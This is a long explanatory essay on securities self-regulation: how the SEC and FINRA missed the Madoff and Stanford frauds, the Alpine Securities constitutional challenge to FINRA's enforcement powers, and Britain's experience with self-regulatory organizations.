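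The bank's reported returns were implausible even by its own account of its investments. It claimed to have earned 12.4 percent in 2002 with at least 40 percent of its money in shares. World stock markets fell by about a quarter that year, which would have lost the bank around 10 percent of its portfolio. Its bonds would have had to earn nearly 40 percent for the bank to reach the return it claimed. The bank also paid the Houston firm 3 percent of each deposit every year. An NASD examiner who noticed this had never known a bank to pay more than about $50 for such a referral.

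The account of the SEC's role comes from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns Regarding Robert Allen Stanford's Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2010).

| Date | Regulator | Warning or examination | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | SEC examiners | They recorded a "possible Ponzi scheme" after six days on site | Enforcement staff opened an inquiry eight months later and closed it within three months, after Stanford withheld documents |
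| 1998 and 2002 | SEC examiners | Two more examinations, between which CD sales grew from $250 million to $1.1 billion | Enforcement staff probably read neither report |
| Autumn 2003 | NASD, then SEC | An anonymous insider described a "massive Ponzi scheme" | An NASD analyst decided the NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC, whose enforcement staff asked for another examination |
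| December 2003 | NASD | A routine examination found that the CDs produced 68 percent of the firm's revenue | The file contains no sign that examiners asked why |
| October 2004 | SEC examiners | A fourth examination found a "very large Ponzi scheme", with $1.5 billion in CDs | The heads of the Fort Worth office and its enforcement program said they were not interested |
| July 2005 | SEC, then NASD | The SEC sent the NASD a five-page letter describing a possible fraud | The NASD decided it could not prove the CDs were securities, and fined the firm $10,000 over its advertising |
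| November 2005 | SEC | A new head of enforcement in Fort Worth sought formal investigative powers | Stanford did not cooperate, and in 2008 the SEC largely stopped work at the Justice Department's request |
| 2007 | NASD, Dallas | A routine examination | Staff left out the CDs because the NASD had already looked at them |
| December 2007 to January 2009 | FINRA, Boca Raton | Examiners investigated the CDs and inspected six branches without warning | FINRA gave its findings to the SEC, which sued in February |

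### Jurisdiction, real and assumed

FINRA had no power to enforce the Investment Advisers Act, so its examination procedures did not cover members' advisory work. But Madoff's two businesses belonged to one company, and Bowsher and colleagues concluded that FINRA could have demanded information about securities trades anywhere in it. The SEC had even less excuse because, according to Hamilton (2009), it could inspect all the firm's books even before Madoff registered as an adviser.

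When Madoff did register, in September 2006, he declared that he managed about $17 billion for 23 clients. His firm kept telling the NASD that it had no customers. Under a contract with the SEC, the NASD ran the database that contained his registration, but most NASD examiners could not open it. Anyone could read the public version on the SEC's website, but the examiner who inspected the firm four months after he registered did not know there was a registration to look for.

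In the Stanford case, the NASD was unsure whether the CDs were securities. American courts do not treat an ordinary CD from an insured American bank as a security, because banking law already protects the depositor. Whether a foreign bank's CD was a security depended largely on how well the bank's own country protected depositors, and Antigua's protection was slight. The NASD's Dallas office relied on cases about American CDs that brokers had repackaged and resold, which had little to do with that question. An examiner who was not a lawyer assessed the arguments with help from a paralegal. A lawyer at headquarters then spoke by phone for about five minutes with a colleague in the general counsel's office, and did not mention that the bank was offshore. Neither of them knew that $1.5 billion was at stake, because the Dallas report had omitted the figure.

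The NASD could have acted without deciding whether the CDs were securities. If customers were selling shares to pay for the CDs, the federal ban on securities fraud covered those sales even if the CDs were not securities. Examiners did not properly check whether customers were doing this. The NASD could also have relied on its rule requiring "just and equitable principles of trade", which covers misconduct unrelated to securities. It had once used that rule against a broker who misused a co-worker's credit card. The director of the Dallas office wrongly believed that the rule applied only when a firm had also broken another rule.

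The SEC also overlooked a simpler charge of fraud under the Investment Advisers Act, which it could have brought even if the CDs were not securities. As an investment adviser, Stanford's Houston firm owed its clients a duty of care, and it had admitted recommending the CDs without investigating what the bank did with the money. The new head of enforcement in Fort Worth did not consider this charge in 2005, partly because she did not learn that the firm was an adviser until January 2010, while testifying to the inspector general's office.

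### Examinations based on the firm's own records

The NASD's 2007 examination of Madoff's firm took 78.5 hours, and the examiner was experienced and well regarded. He found that the firm had understated its capital of more than $543 million by $7,201.68. The work was careful, but it was designed to confirm that the assets on the firm's books existed, so it could not reveal a bank account that the firm had left off its books. When the examiner asked for bank statements, the firm supplied the broker-dealer's statements and withheld the JPMorgan Chase ones.

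Even these selected records contained clues. The firm had suddenly begun to report commissions, which made up 23 percent of its revenue in the quarter under review. NASD software flagged a new source of revenue only if it exceeded 25 percent. The examiner asked about the commissions anyway. Someone at the firm told him they came from trades for its London affiliate, and he did not ask for proof. The money had really come from the Ponzi scheme, and Madoff had sent it through London to disguise its origin.

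The largest check in the file, for $524,611.03, was to Cohmad Securities, a small broker-dealer that Madoff partly owned and that shared his offices. Cohmad told the NASD that Madoff was paying it to execute trades. In 2005, however, it received exactly $581,150.17 in eight months of the year, which is hardly possible for fees that depend on trading volume. Cohmad was actually bringing investors into the scheme. The NASD assigned firms to examiners alphabetically, so different teams examined Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities and Cohmad, and nobody compared the two firms' records of the payments.

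SEC examiners were more suspicious of Madoff and caught him in contradictions. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". The examiners usually responded to such contradictions by asking him to explain. The New York team had the names and addresses of his clients but contacted none of them, and some of its members feared legal liability if they did.

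### Inexperience, reputation and mishandled tips

Both of the SEC's examination teams lacked people who knew how to verify investment returns, and for much of the time they also lacked a direct supervisor. The enforcement staff who took over in 2006 had little experience trading shares and options. Inexperience explains the Stanford case less well, because SEC examiners there recognized the fraud after six days but had difficulty persuading enforcement staff to act. Senior officials in Fort Worth believed Washington judged them on how many cases they brought, which the staff called "stats", and they discouraged cases that would be slow or legally novel.

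Madoff's standing may also have protected him. He had chaired Nasdaq, his brother had been vice chair of the NASD's board, and his son had served on its National Adjudicatory Council. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign of favorable treatment. Kotz found no improper influence on the SEC's examinations and cleared an SEC official who had worked on Madoff's case and later married his niece. But deference can be harder to detect than a favor. Examiners repeatedly accepted implausible answers from Madoff, while an SEC branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and refused his thick file of evidence, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

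Other warnings reached the wrong people or were passed on incompletely. When the NASD's analyst forwarded the insider's letter about Stanford to the SEC in 2003, he recorded in the NASD's database that the NASD had no jurisdiction. The database did not include the letter, and nobody in the Dallas office read the letter until May 2009. By then the NASD or FINRA had received credible warnings about the CDs from at least five sources, but no single employee had known about all of them. At the SEC, two teams examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the documents it wanted.

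Examinations that missed a fraud could also help it attract investors. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Stanford's salespeople claimed that the agency had given the CDs a clean bill of health. Some private investors studied Madoff's claims and stayed away. Although they had no legal power to demand records, they could decline to invest without proving fraud.

### Whether self-regulation was to blame

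The SEC did worse than FINRA with Madoff even though it has no members to answer to, so answering to members does not seem to explain FINRA's failure. The SEC had the complaints, jurisdiction over advisers and the power to issue subpoenas, none of which the NASD had. InvestmentNews' *Is Schapiro the right person to reform the SEC?* judged FINRA as incompetent as the SEC. That seems fair for Stanford but harsh for Madoff, because FINRA knew far less about him than the SEC did.

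FINRA's own offices also differed. The Dallas staff dropped the CDs because they doubted that the CDs were securities, while the director in Boca Raton told his team to investigate them either way. His examiners did not have the SEC's 2005 letter and had to start from scratch. They interviewed former employees, who said that someone in the Houston firm's Mississippi office managed the bank's investments. They learned from the branch inspections that only Stanford and one associate knew where most of the money was. Rules and funding cannot explain the difference between the offices, because both were the same. But the comparison is imperfect, because Madoff's arrest had made everyone more alert by the time of the inspections.

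Self-regulation still contributed in one way, by giving each regulator another to rely on. In June 2005, the SEC's enforcement staff decided to refer Stanford to the NASD, apparently as a step toward closing their own inquiry. The lead examiner on the NASD's routine examination misread the referral as a sign that the SEC had taken over the inquiry into the CDs, and stopped looking into them. The NASD's Dallas director was shocked that the SEC, which had subpoena power, wanted help from the NASD, which did not, but he did not tell the SEC. By the time the SEC sued, investors' holdings in the CDs had grown by more than $5 billion.

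The reports also provide limited evidence about capture. FINRA's governors were reviewing their own organization, and their lawyers interviewed only its current employees. Their report covers how individual examinations failed but not whether members' influence had shaped the whole program, for example by keeping examinations cheap or making them depend on firms' own records. The SEC's failure shows that a regulator can make such mistakes without being captured, but it does not show that FINRA was free of industry influence.

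### The reforms and their results

In March 2009, FINRA opened an Office of the Whistleblower, where experienced staff review serious tips as soon as they arrive. It later set up a central fraud unit. It also began to review employment disputes in arbitration for allegations of fraud, after failing to follow up two such disputes involving Stanford's brokers. Bowsher and colleagues wanted FINRA to go further and end its "virtual total reliance" on data from member firms by confirming some of it with banks and auditors.

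The SEC accepted all 37 of the inspector general's recommendations about its examinations, including one that examiners verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. More than 300 of its examination staff began training as certified fraud examiners. In *Statement From Chairman Schapiro on OIG Report 526*, Schapiro (2010) responded to the Stanford findings by saying that much had changed since 2005. Mary Schapiro had run FINRA during the last years of both frauds, until she became the SEC's chair in January 2009.

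A 2010 SEC rule came closest to requiring the check of clients' assets that nobody had made. Most advisers with custody of clients' assets must now let an independent accountant verify them once a year, without advance notice. If the adviser or a related firm holds the assets itself, as Madoff's did, the accountant must be one that the national audit regulator inspects. The inspection requirement matters because Madoff's auditor signed reports on the firm without doing the audits. However, the adviser still chooses and pays the accountant.

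Congress added rewards for tips in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC has since paid more than $2 billion in rewards, so the program clearly produces cases. But regulators had enough tips about Madoff and Stanford, and a reward does not ensure that the person who reads a tip understands it.

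It is much harder to tell whether regulators would now catch a similar fraud sooner, because nobody knows how many they are missing. Early figures measured activity, such as the twelve matters FINRA's whistleblower office had sent to the SEC by September 2009, and not how many of those matters were real frauds. Two years later, the SEC still had no consistent measures for judging FINRA's performance, according to Boston Consulting Group findings reported by Financial Advisor.

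Congress did not adopt the committee's most ambitious proposal, which was to let FINRA regulate investment advisers. Bowsher and colleagues argued that FINRA might have caught Madoff if it could have examined both of his businesses together. That is possible, but the SEC could already examine both and did not catch him. A lawyer quoted by Financial Advisor opposed the idea, arguing that FINRA had not proved itself competent to protect the public. FINRA still cannot enforce the Investment Advisers Act, even against the many brokers who are also registered as advisers.

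## Alpine Securities v. FINRA and the constitutional limits on private enforcement

After the Madoff and Stanford frauds, critics questioned how well FINRA used its powers. Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, has asked the courts to decide whether a private body may hold those powers at all. It specializes in clearing trades in microcap shares, the thinly traded shares of very small companies.

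### The charges and the two attempts to expel Alpine

According to FINRA, its Enforcement Department charged Alpine in August 2019, partly over a new $5,000 monthly account fee. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2022), a hearing panel found that Alpine had treated customers' money and securities as its own, traded without permission, charged unfair prices and withdrawn capital without authorization. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and permanently stop misusing customers' property.

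Alpine's appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, Enforcement began a second, expedited proceeding to expel the firm. It alleged that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. A later order by FINRA (2025) put the total at $2.3 million and listed charges for custody, safekeeping and market making among the disputed fees. An expulsion in this proceeding would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

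Alpine had sued FINRA in October 2022, and it now asked for an injunction against the expedited case. Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington denied the injunction in June 2023. Four weeks later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court halted the expedited case until it could decide Alpine's appeal (*Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, 2023).

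### The November 2024 ruling

The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal on November 22, 2024. Judge Millett, writing for the majority, reasoned that federal law makes FINRA membership a condition of most securities business, so expelling a firm effectively shuts it out of the industry. A private body may exercise that kind of power only under a government agency's supervision. The SEC could suspend an expulsion during an appeal but did not have to, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business before the SEC finished its review, making FINRA's decision effectively final.

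The majority concluded that Alpine was likely to win on this point. It allowed FINRA to continue the expedited proceeding but barred it from enforcing any expulsion until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion on the merits or Alpine had missed the deadline to request review.

This ruling was preliminary and covered only one sanction in one kind of proceeding. The majority did not decide whether FINRA is part of the government, whether the Constitution governs how it chooses its hearing officers, or whether it may impose lesser sanctions before the SEC reviews them. Alpine had asked the court to stop the whole proceeding, citing *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described an unconstitutional proceeding as a "here-and-now injury". The majority read *Axon* as a reason to let courts hear such objections early, but did not think the injury was automatically serious enough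 to justify an injunction, because a later court could still overturn the result.

Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding. He argued that FINRA exercises significant executive power when it investigates, prosecutes and judges a firm legally required to submit to it. The Constitution gives such power to the president and to officers who answer to the president. On this view, SEC review of the final decision comes too late, because private employees have already chosen the target and built the case. In a 2023 opinion, Walker had instead compared FINRA's hearing officers with the SEC's in-house judges. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* discusses the tension between the two opinions over how far the government controls FINRA. Under either opinion, FINRA's enforcement is probably unconstitutional, but a court would have to choose between them before ordering a remedy.

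### After the ruling

Chief Justice John Roberts rejected an emergency request from Alpine in March 2025. Less than two weeks later, the National Adjudicatory Council decided the original appeal in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025). ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025) reports that the council upheld the expulsion but cut the restitution to a little over $802,000. A reduction that large is an argument for reviewing FINRA's first decisions before they do permanent damage, although the council still upheld the expulsion. Alpine appealed to the SEC in April, and the expulsion cannot take effect unless the SEC upholds it.

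On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's challenge to the D.C. Circuit's ruling, without deciding whether that ruling was correct. The Justice Department had opposed review, arguing that the case was a poor one for deciding the constitutional questions, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

The same day, FINRA responded to the ruling by filing a rule change that delays expulsions until the SEC has had a chance to review them. FINRA designated the change "noncontroversial", which let it take effect without the SEC's approval, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. The SEC has since cited the ruling and the amended rules in suspending FINRA's expulsion of a crowdfunding website, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member*.

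Alpine's lawsuit then returned to Judge Howell, who dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She rejected seven of its eight claims, including one under the First Amendment and one alleging that FINRA denies due process by acting as both prosecutor and judge. She held that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned jury trials. One of Alpine's lawyers said the company would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

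### What delay costs investors

A firm waiting for the SEC to review its expulsion keeps its customers' accounts and can go on charging them. The fees in the expedited case were charged over at most 13 months, between the panel's order and Enforcement's second attempt. Even on the lower figure of $2.3 million, customers were paying at least $175,000 a month in fees that FINRA considered improper. At that rate, a year of SEC review would cost them more than $2 million. Expulsion is meant for the few firms that charge such fees, though the claims in this case are allegations.

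Restitution can repay customers later only if the firm still has the money. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, supported FINRA in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2023).

Immediate expulsion can also do harm, since the SEC cannot revive a firm that has closed. The D.C. Circuit's rule protects wrongly expelled firms but puts customers of rightly expelled firms at greater risk. Regulators can reduce that risk. A hearing panel's order to stop misusing customers' property can still bind the firm during an appeal, and the SEC can ask a federal court to freeze a firm's assets, as it did with Stanford's. The Exchange Act sets no deadline for expulsion appeals, but the SEC could also decide them faster.

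### Private nondelegation, from coal to horse racing

The private nondelegation doctrine limits what government power a private body may exercise. Alpine's argument from it has three steps:

1. FINRA exercises government power when it enforces federal securities law against firms that have to join it.
2. A private body may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency.
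3. FINRA is not subordinate in enforcement, because its staff decide whom to investigate and charge without asking the SEC.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for their competitors. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission kept "authority and surveillance" over the boards and set the prices itself. Several appeals courts later relied on the same reasoning to uphold the NASD's powers.

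FINRA's *Brief for Defendant-Appellee* (2023) disputes the third step, pointing to the SEC's supervision. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and can cancel its sanctions under section 19. Howell agreed that FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC" at every stage. But the coal boards in *Sunshine* only proposed prices and did not prosecute anyone, so the case does not settle how closely an agency must supervise a private prosecutor.

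The best recent test of that question comes from horse racing. In 2020, Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress borrowed much of the design from FINRA. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC that power, in wording close to the law that gives the SEC its power over FINRA.

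The amended law divided the courts. The Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit largely agreed in 2024. They reasoned that the FTC could write rules to control how the Authority enforced the law, and could review its penalties afresh. In July 2024, the Fifth Circuit accepted the Authority's rulemaking but not its enforcement, because the Authority could investigate, search premises, bring charges and impose penalties on its own, and the FTC became involved only at the end. In June 2025, the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, the Court had upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps to run, because the company's role was subordinate to the government's.

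The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority because the SEC can take over enforcement from FINRA, sanction it and remove its officers, while the FTC had no comparable powers over the Authority. These are real legal differences, but the SEC rarely uses these powers, and FINRA would look less well supervised to a court that considered how often it does.

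Most cases also never reach SEC review, because firms that settle give up their appeals. In contested cases, the SEC may rely entirely on the record that FINRA's panel compiled. The SEC does overturn some sanctions, so Dochtor Kennedy, whose firm represents brokers, went too far in telling Financial Planning that this reliance makes the review "symbolic at best". Still, a broker who could not obtain a document or a witness for FINRA's hearing will have trouble using that evidence on appeal.

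### Appointment and removal of officers

Alpine's second argument starts from the opposite assumption, that FINRA is part of the government. The Constitution allows only the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States", and senior officers need the Senate's consent. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers because they held continuing posts and exercised significant authority, such as taking testimony and ruling on evidence. FINRA's hearing officers do much the same work, but FINRA hires them itself, so their appointments are invalid if they are federal officers.

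FINRA argues that its hearing officers work for a private company. The usual test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. A corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public goals and permanently controls the appointment of most of its directors. FINRA fails that test because the government appoints none of its governors. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court contrasted the Board, which Congress created and whose members the SEC appoints, with private securities SROs.

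Howell accepted this answer and noted that dealers had set up the NASD in 1939 "without any government intervention". This is right about who appointed its leaders, but it omits that Congress had passed the Maloney Act a year earlier so that such an association could register, and that from 1983 Congress required almost all dealers with public customers to join. The *Lebron* test, however, depends on who controls the organization, not on how much its members need it.

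Alpine's appointments claim depends on FINRA being part of the government, and its private nondelegation claim depends on FINRA being private. Alpine can plead both and needs only one to succeed. To defeat both, FINRA has to show that it is private enough to hire its own judges and subordinate enough to the SEC to enforce federal law.

Alpine also argued that the president must be able to control FINRA's leaders. If FINRA is governmental, *Free Enterprise Fund* supports that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the audit regulator's members were too protected from removal, because the SEC could remove them only for cause and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The SEC can likewise remove FINRA's officers only for specified kinds of misconduct.

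*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the upper of those two layers. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging any of the misconduct the FTC's statute requires for removal. That September, the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered whether such limits are constitutional. The argument for letting presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will also applies to SEC commissioners, especially since the Exchange Act does not expressly protect them from removal.

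At-will removal of SEC commissioners eliminates one of the two layers of protection, which weakens Alpine's complaint about removal but not its complaint about appointments. It also strengthens FINRA's defense against the nondelegation claim, because the agency that supervises FINRA then answers directly to an elected president. But it makes the SEC less independent. A president could press the SEC to rewrite a FINRA rule or go easy on a favored firm. In appeals from FINRA's sanctions, this influence could only help the accused, because the SEC cannot increase a sanction.

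### Jury trials after Jarkesy

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed on a hedge fund manager and his firm in its own tribunal. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases like those that common-law courts decided. The Court held that the amendment applied because only those courts could historically impose civil penalties, and because the SEC's fraud charges closely resembled common-law fraud. It also rejected the SEC's argument that the case fell within an exception for cases involving "public rights", which Congress may assign to agencies.

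To extend this ruling to FINRA, a broker must show that the government is responsible for the penalty, that the charge and the penalty resemble those of the old common-law courts, and that joining FINRA did not waive the right to a jury. FINRA can contest each point. Its hearings are private, its members agree to its rules, and many of those rules have no common-law equivalent. Bars also differ from fines because agencies have historically imposed them without juries, as DLA Piper (2026) notes of the SEC's industry bars. A FINRA hearing officer rejected one broker's demand for a jury in the *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026). The broker was charged with failing to supervise a firm's cash management business, which is much further from common-law fraud than the charge in *Jarkesy*.

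The first point is harder for FINRA to make once the SEC has affirmed a sanction. Howell accepted that the SEC's affirmance is government action but held that it does not make FINRA's earlier hearing government action. She wrote that an appeals court could reverse the sanction if it thought a jury was necessary. She therefore sent the jury claim to the appeals courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

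One of those courts, the Sixth Circuit, has already given brokers some encouragement. Eric Smith controlled a brokerage firm but never registered with FINRA. FINRA found that he had sold bonds using false statements, barred him, and ordered him to pay $130,000 to four investors, or to FINRA if nobody could find them. The SEC affirmed. In *Smith v. SEC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that Smith had lost his jury claim by not raising it before the SEC, but the majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Judge Chad Readler's opinion closely followed the two-part test in *Jarkesy*, beginning with the restitution order, according to Troutman (2026). The possible payment to FINRA matters because returning money to victims is a traditional remedy of judges sitting without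 juries, while paying the regulator looks more like a fine.

One judge asked separately whether Congress can make brokers surrender jury rights as a condition of doing business. Another objected to the court discussing a question it could not decide. The investor Mark Cuban and several legal groups urged the court to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). Regardless of the outcome of that request, brokers must raise the jury claim at the SEC.

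Challengers must also choose the right court. In *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), a district judge in North Carolina dismissed a broker's constitutional challenge because by then the Fourth Circuit could review the case. These rules favor FINRA in the short term, since challengers must go through years of proceedings before a court reaches the constitutional question.

If the appeals courts require juries, FINRA will have nowhere to hold the trials. The Second Circuit held in *Fiero* that the Exchange Act gives SROs no right to sue to collect their fines. The SEC would have to bring the fraud cases itself, unless Congress let FINRA bring them in court or FINRA sought only bars and expulsions.

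### Private for constitutional duties, public for immunity

Most courts have treated FINRA as private when someone claims constitutional rights against it. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), brokers under criminal investigation objected when the NASD demanded their testimony, fearing that prosecutors would use it. The Second Circuit held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not protect them from the NASD, because it was a private body and they had not shown that prosecutors were behind its demands. The result would probably be different if prosecutors were directing FINRA's questions. Otherwise, a broker who refuses to answer can lose their career.

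Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds Alpine Wins Important Injunction* compares the traditional view of expulsion from FINRA to a country club ejecting a member who cheats at poker. The comparison fails because the ejected member can play poker somewhere else, while an expelled firm generally cannot stay in the securities business.

When someone seeks damages, courts stress the public side of FINRA's work and give it absolute immunity for regulatory acts. In the *Standard* case, that immunity covered even a disputed statement the NASD had made to win its members' votes. Some suits fail before the court considers immunity because the plaintiff has no right to sue. For that reason, a broker who wanted five customer complaints erased lost *William John McBride, Jr. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* in the federal district court in Washington.

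These positions are compatible because FINRA's constitutional duties depend mainly on who controls it, while its immunity depends on what it was doing. But a firm that FINRA injures can have fewer remedies than it would against an ordinary company, which it could sue, or a government agency, which must follow the Constitution.

FINRA is also not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal agencies' records, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and decisions. Being outside the Administrative Procedure Act matters more for FINRA's informal decisions, such as which firms to investigate, than for its rules, because the SEC publishes the rules for comment and courts can review the SEC's approval of them. The public can request the SEC's own records about FINRA, but the SEC can withhold some of them. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit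 let the SEC withhold documents from its inspections of FINRA's arbitration program under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for reports on financial institutions.

### Proposals to move FINRA's powers to the SEC

Some Republicans want to end FINRA's enforcement role. Representative Lisa McClain's bill would transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. The Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the policy book of Project 2025, recommended abolishing FINRA and merging its functions into the SEC, citing lower costs, due process and accountability to Congress.

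Transferring FINRA's duties to the SEC would largely answer the constitutional objections about private power and appointments. Brokers could assert constitutional rights against their examiners, and the public could request examiners' records, subject to the usual exemptions. But under *Jarkesy*, which binds the SEC directly, the agency would have to take fraud cases to court whenever it wanted fines, and it would probably bring fewer of them.

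The SEC would also have to absorb an organization with about 3,700 employees and a $1.62 billion budget, while the SEC's own budget is only about $2.1 billion. Congress could keep charging the industry, but it would then decide each year how much of the money the SEC could spend. The SEC gave up regulating brokers directly in 1983, though it never had FINRA's staff or money for that work. A transfer would succeed only if the staff and money moved too, and FINRA's examiners might not accept government pay.

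Congress could instead leave FINRA in place and have the SEC appoint its board, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. That would give the government more control and weaken the nondelegation argument. It would also make FINRA much more like the government body Alpine says it already is, which would strengthen brokers' claims to jury trials and other constitutional protections.

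## Why Britain abolished its self-regulatory organizations

Britain has already done much of what FINRA's abolitionists want. Private SROs began regulating most of its investment business in 1988, and in May 1997 the government announced that a single statutory regulator would replace them. Scandals between those dates prompted the decision, although government bodies had also failed in some of them. The new regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), also had serious failures, and Parliament replaced it in 2013.

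### From the Gower report to the 1986 Act

The investment firm Norton Warburg collapsed in 1981. The Department of Trade had recently renewed its license, and the Bank of England had advised its own former employees to invest their redundancy pay with the firm. The government asked the law professor L.C.B. Gower to review investor protection. *Regulators as Rule Makers* (Black, 1993) recounts Gower's finding that the existing law had created "a fringe and an elite". More than 400 established firms had exemptions from licensing, and investment managers and advisers needed no license at all.

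Gower proposed requiring authorization for everyone in the investment business. SROs would handle daily regulation under a government department or, as he preferred, an independent commission. This was close to the American design, but ministers and the Bank of England did not want a British SEC. They expected it to be slow and legalistic, and feared it would drive business out of London.

Meanwhile, the London Stock Exchange had agreed in 1983 to abolish fixed commissions by the end of 1986, in return for an exemption from competition law. Its rules had also kept brokers, who acted for customers, separate from jobbers, who traded for themselves. That separation ended too, and banks bought both kinds of firm. One company could now advise customers, manage their money and sell them shares it owned, so the government needed rules on conflicts of interest quickly. In October 1984, the responsible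 minister, Norman Tebbit, settled on "self-regulation within a statutory framework", according to a list of government papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

### The Securities and Investments Board and the SROs

The *Financial Services Act 1986* gave regulatory powers to a minister, who delegated most of them to the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company. The Bank of England and the government jointly appointed SIB's board, and the industry paid its costs. Below SIB were five SROs, funded by their members.

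| SRO | Whom it regulated | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The Securities Association | Stockbrokers and securities dealers | Merged into the Securities and Futures Authority (SFA) in 1991 |
| Association of Futures Brokers and Dealers | Futures brokers | Merged into the SFA in 1991 |
| Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO) | Fund managers, including those of pension funds | Gave way to the FSA |
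| Life Assurance and Unit Trust Regulatory Organisation (Lautro) | Life insurers and investment funds, in their marketing | Gave way to the Personal Investment Authority (PIA) from 1994 |
| Financial Intermediaries, Managers and Brokers Regulatory Association (Fimbra) | Independent advisers and small brokers | Gave way to the PIA from 1994 |

Practitioners sat on the SROs' governing bodies. The Act required enough independent members to balance the members' interests against the public's, but did not set a number. An SRO also had to be able to stop a member from resigning to escape discipline. Firms did not have to join an SRO; they could apply to SIB for authorization instead. Only 77 firms were using this route in April 1993, compared with about 9,600 in the SROs. But because the route existed, no private body could shut a firm out of the business, as Alpine says FINRA can.

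SIB had less control over its SROs than the SEC has over FINRA, whose rules the SEC approves in advance and whose sanctions it reviews. At first, SIB judged whether an SRO's rules as a whole protected investors as well as SIB's own rules did. After Parliament amended the Act in 1989, SIB could write principles and core rules that bound all firms, but the SROs still enforced them. SIB could investigate an SRO's member only if the SRO asked it to or seemed unable or unwilling to do so itself. It could revoke the recognition of an SRO that failed to meet the Act's conditions, but it had no other way to make SROs merge or give up part of their jurisdiction. It monitored the SROs' work mainly through their written self-assessments.

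Dividing the industry by trade left some SROs much poorer than others. Fimbra's members had the lowest total revenue and were the most likely to fail. In the year to March 1993, they accounted for £15.6 million of the £17 million cost of compensating customers of failed firms. Lautro's members, whose products Fimbra's members sold, had to cover much of Fimbra's share during this period. This was one reason for creating the PIA, which brought both groups into one SRO.

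### The mis-selling of personal pensions

Many British employers offered final salary pensions, which typically paid a sixtieth of an employee's final salary for each year of service. A nurse who retired on £18,000 after 30 years would receive £9,000 a year. In 1988, the government stopped employers from making membership compulsory and encouraged people to buy personal pensions instead. A personal pension depended on investment returns, less the provider's charges, and the buyer usually lost the employer's contributions. Salespeople earned commission only if the nurse switched. They persuaded large numbers of teachers, nurses, council workers and others to leave their employers' schemes or not to join them.

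In 1994, regulators ordered firms to review personal pensions sold between April 29, 1988, and June 30, 1994, according to the Scottish Public Pensions Agency's *The Pensions Review 1994*. The new regulatory system began on the first of those dates, so all the sales under review took place while the SROs were responsible. The Act already required SIB's rules to make advisers consider a customer's circumstances. The main problem was therefore poor enforcement, although the government had helped to create the market by promoting personal pensions.

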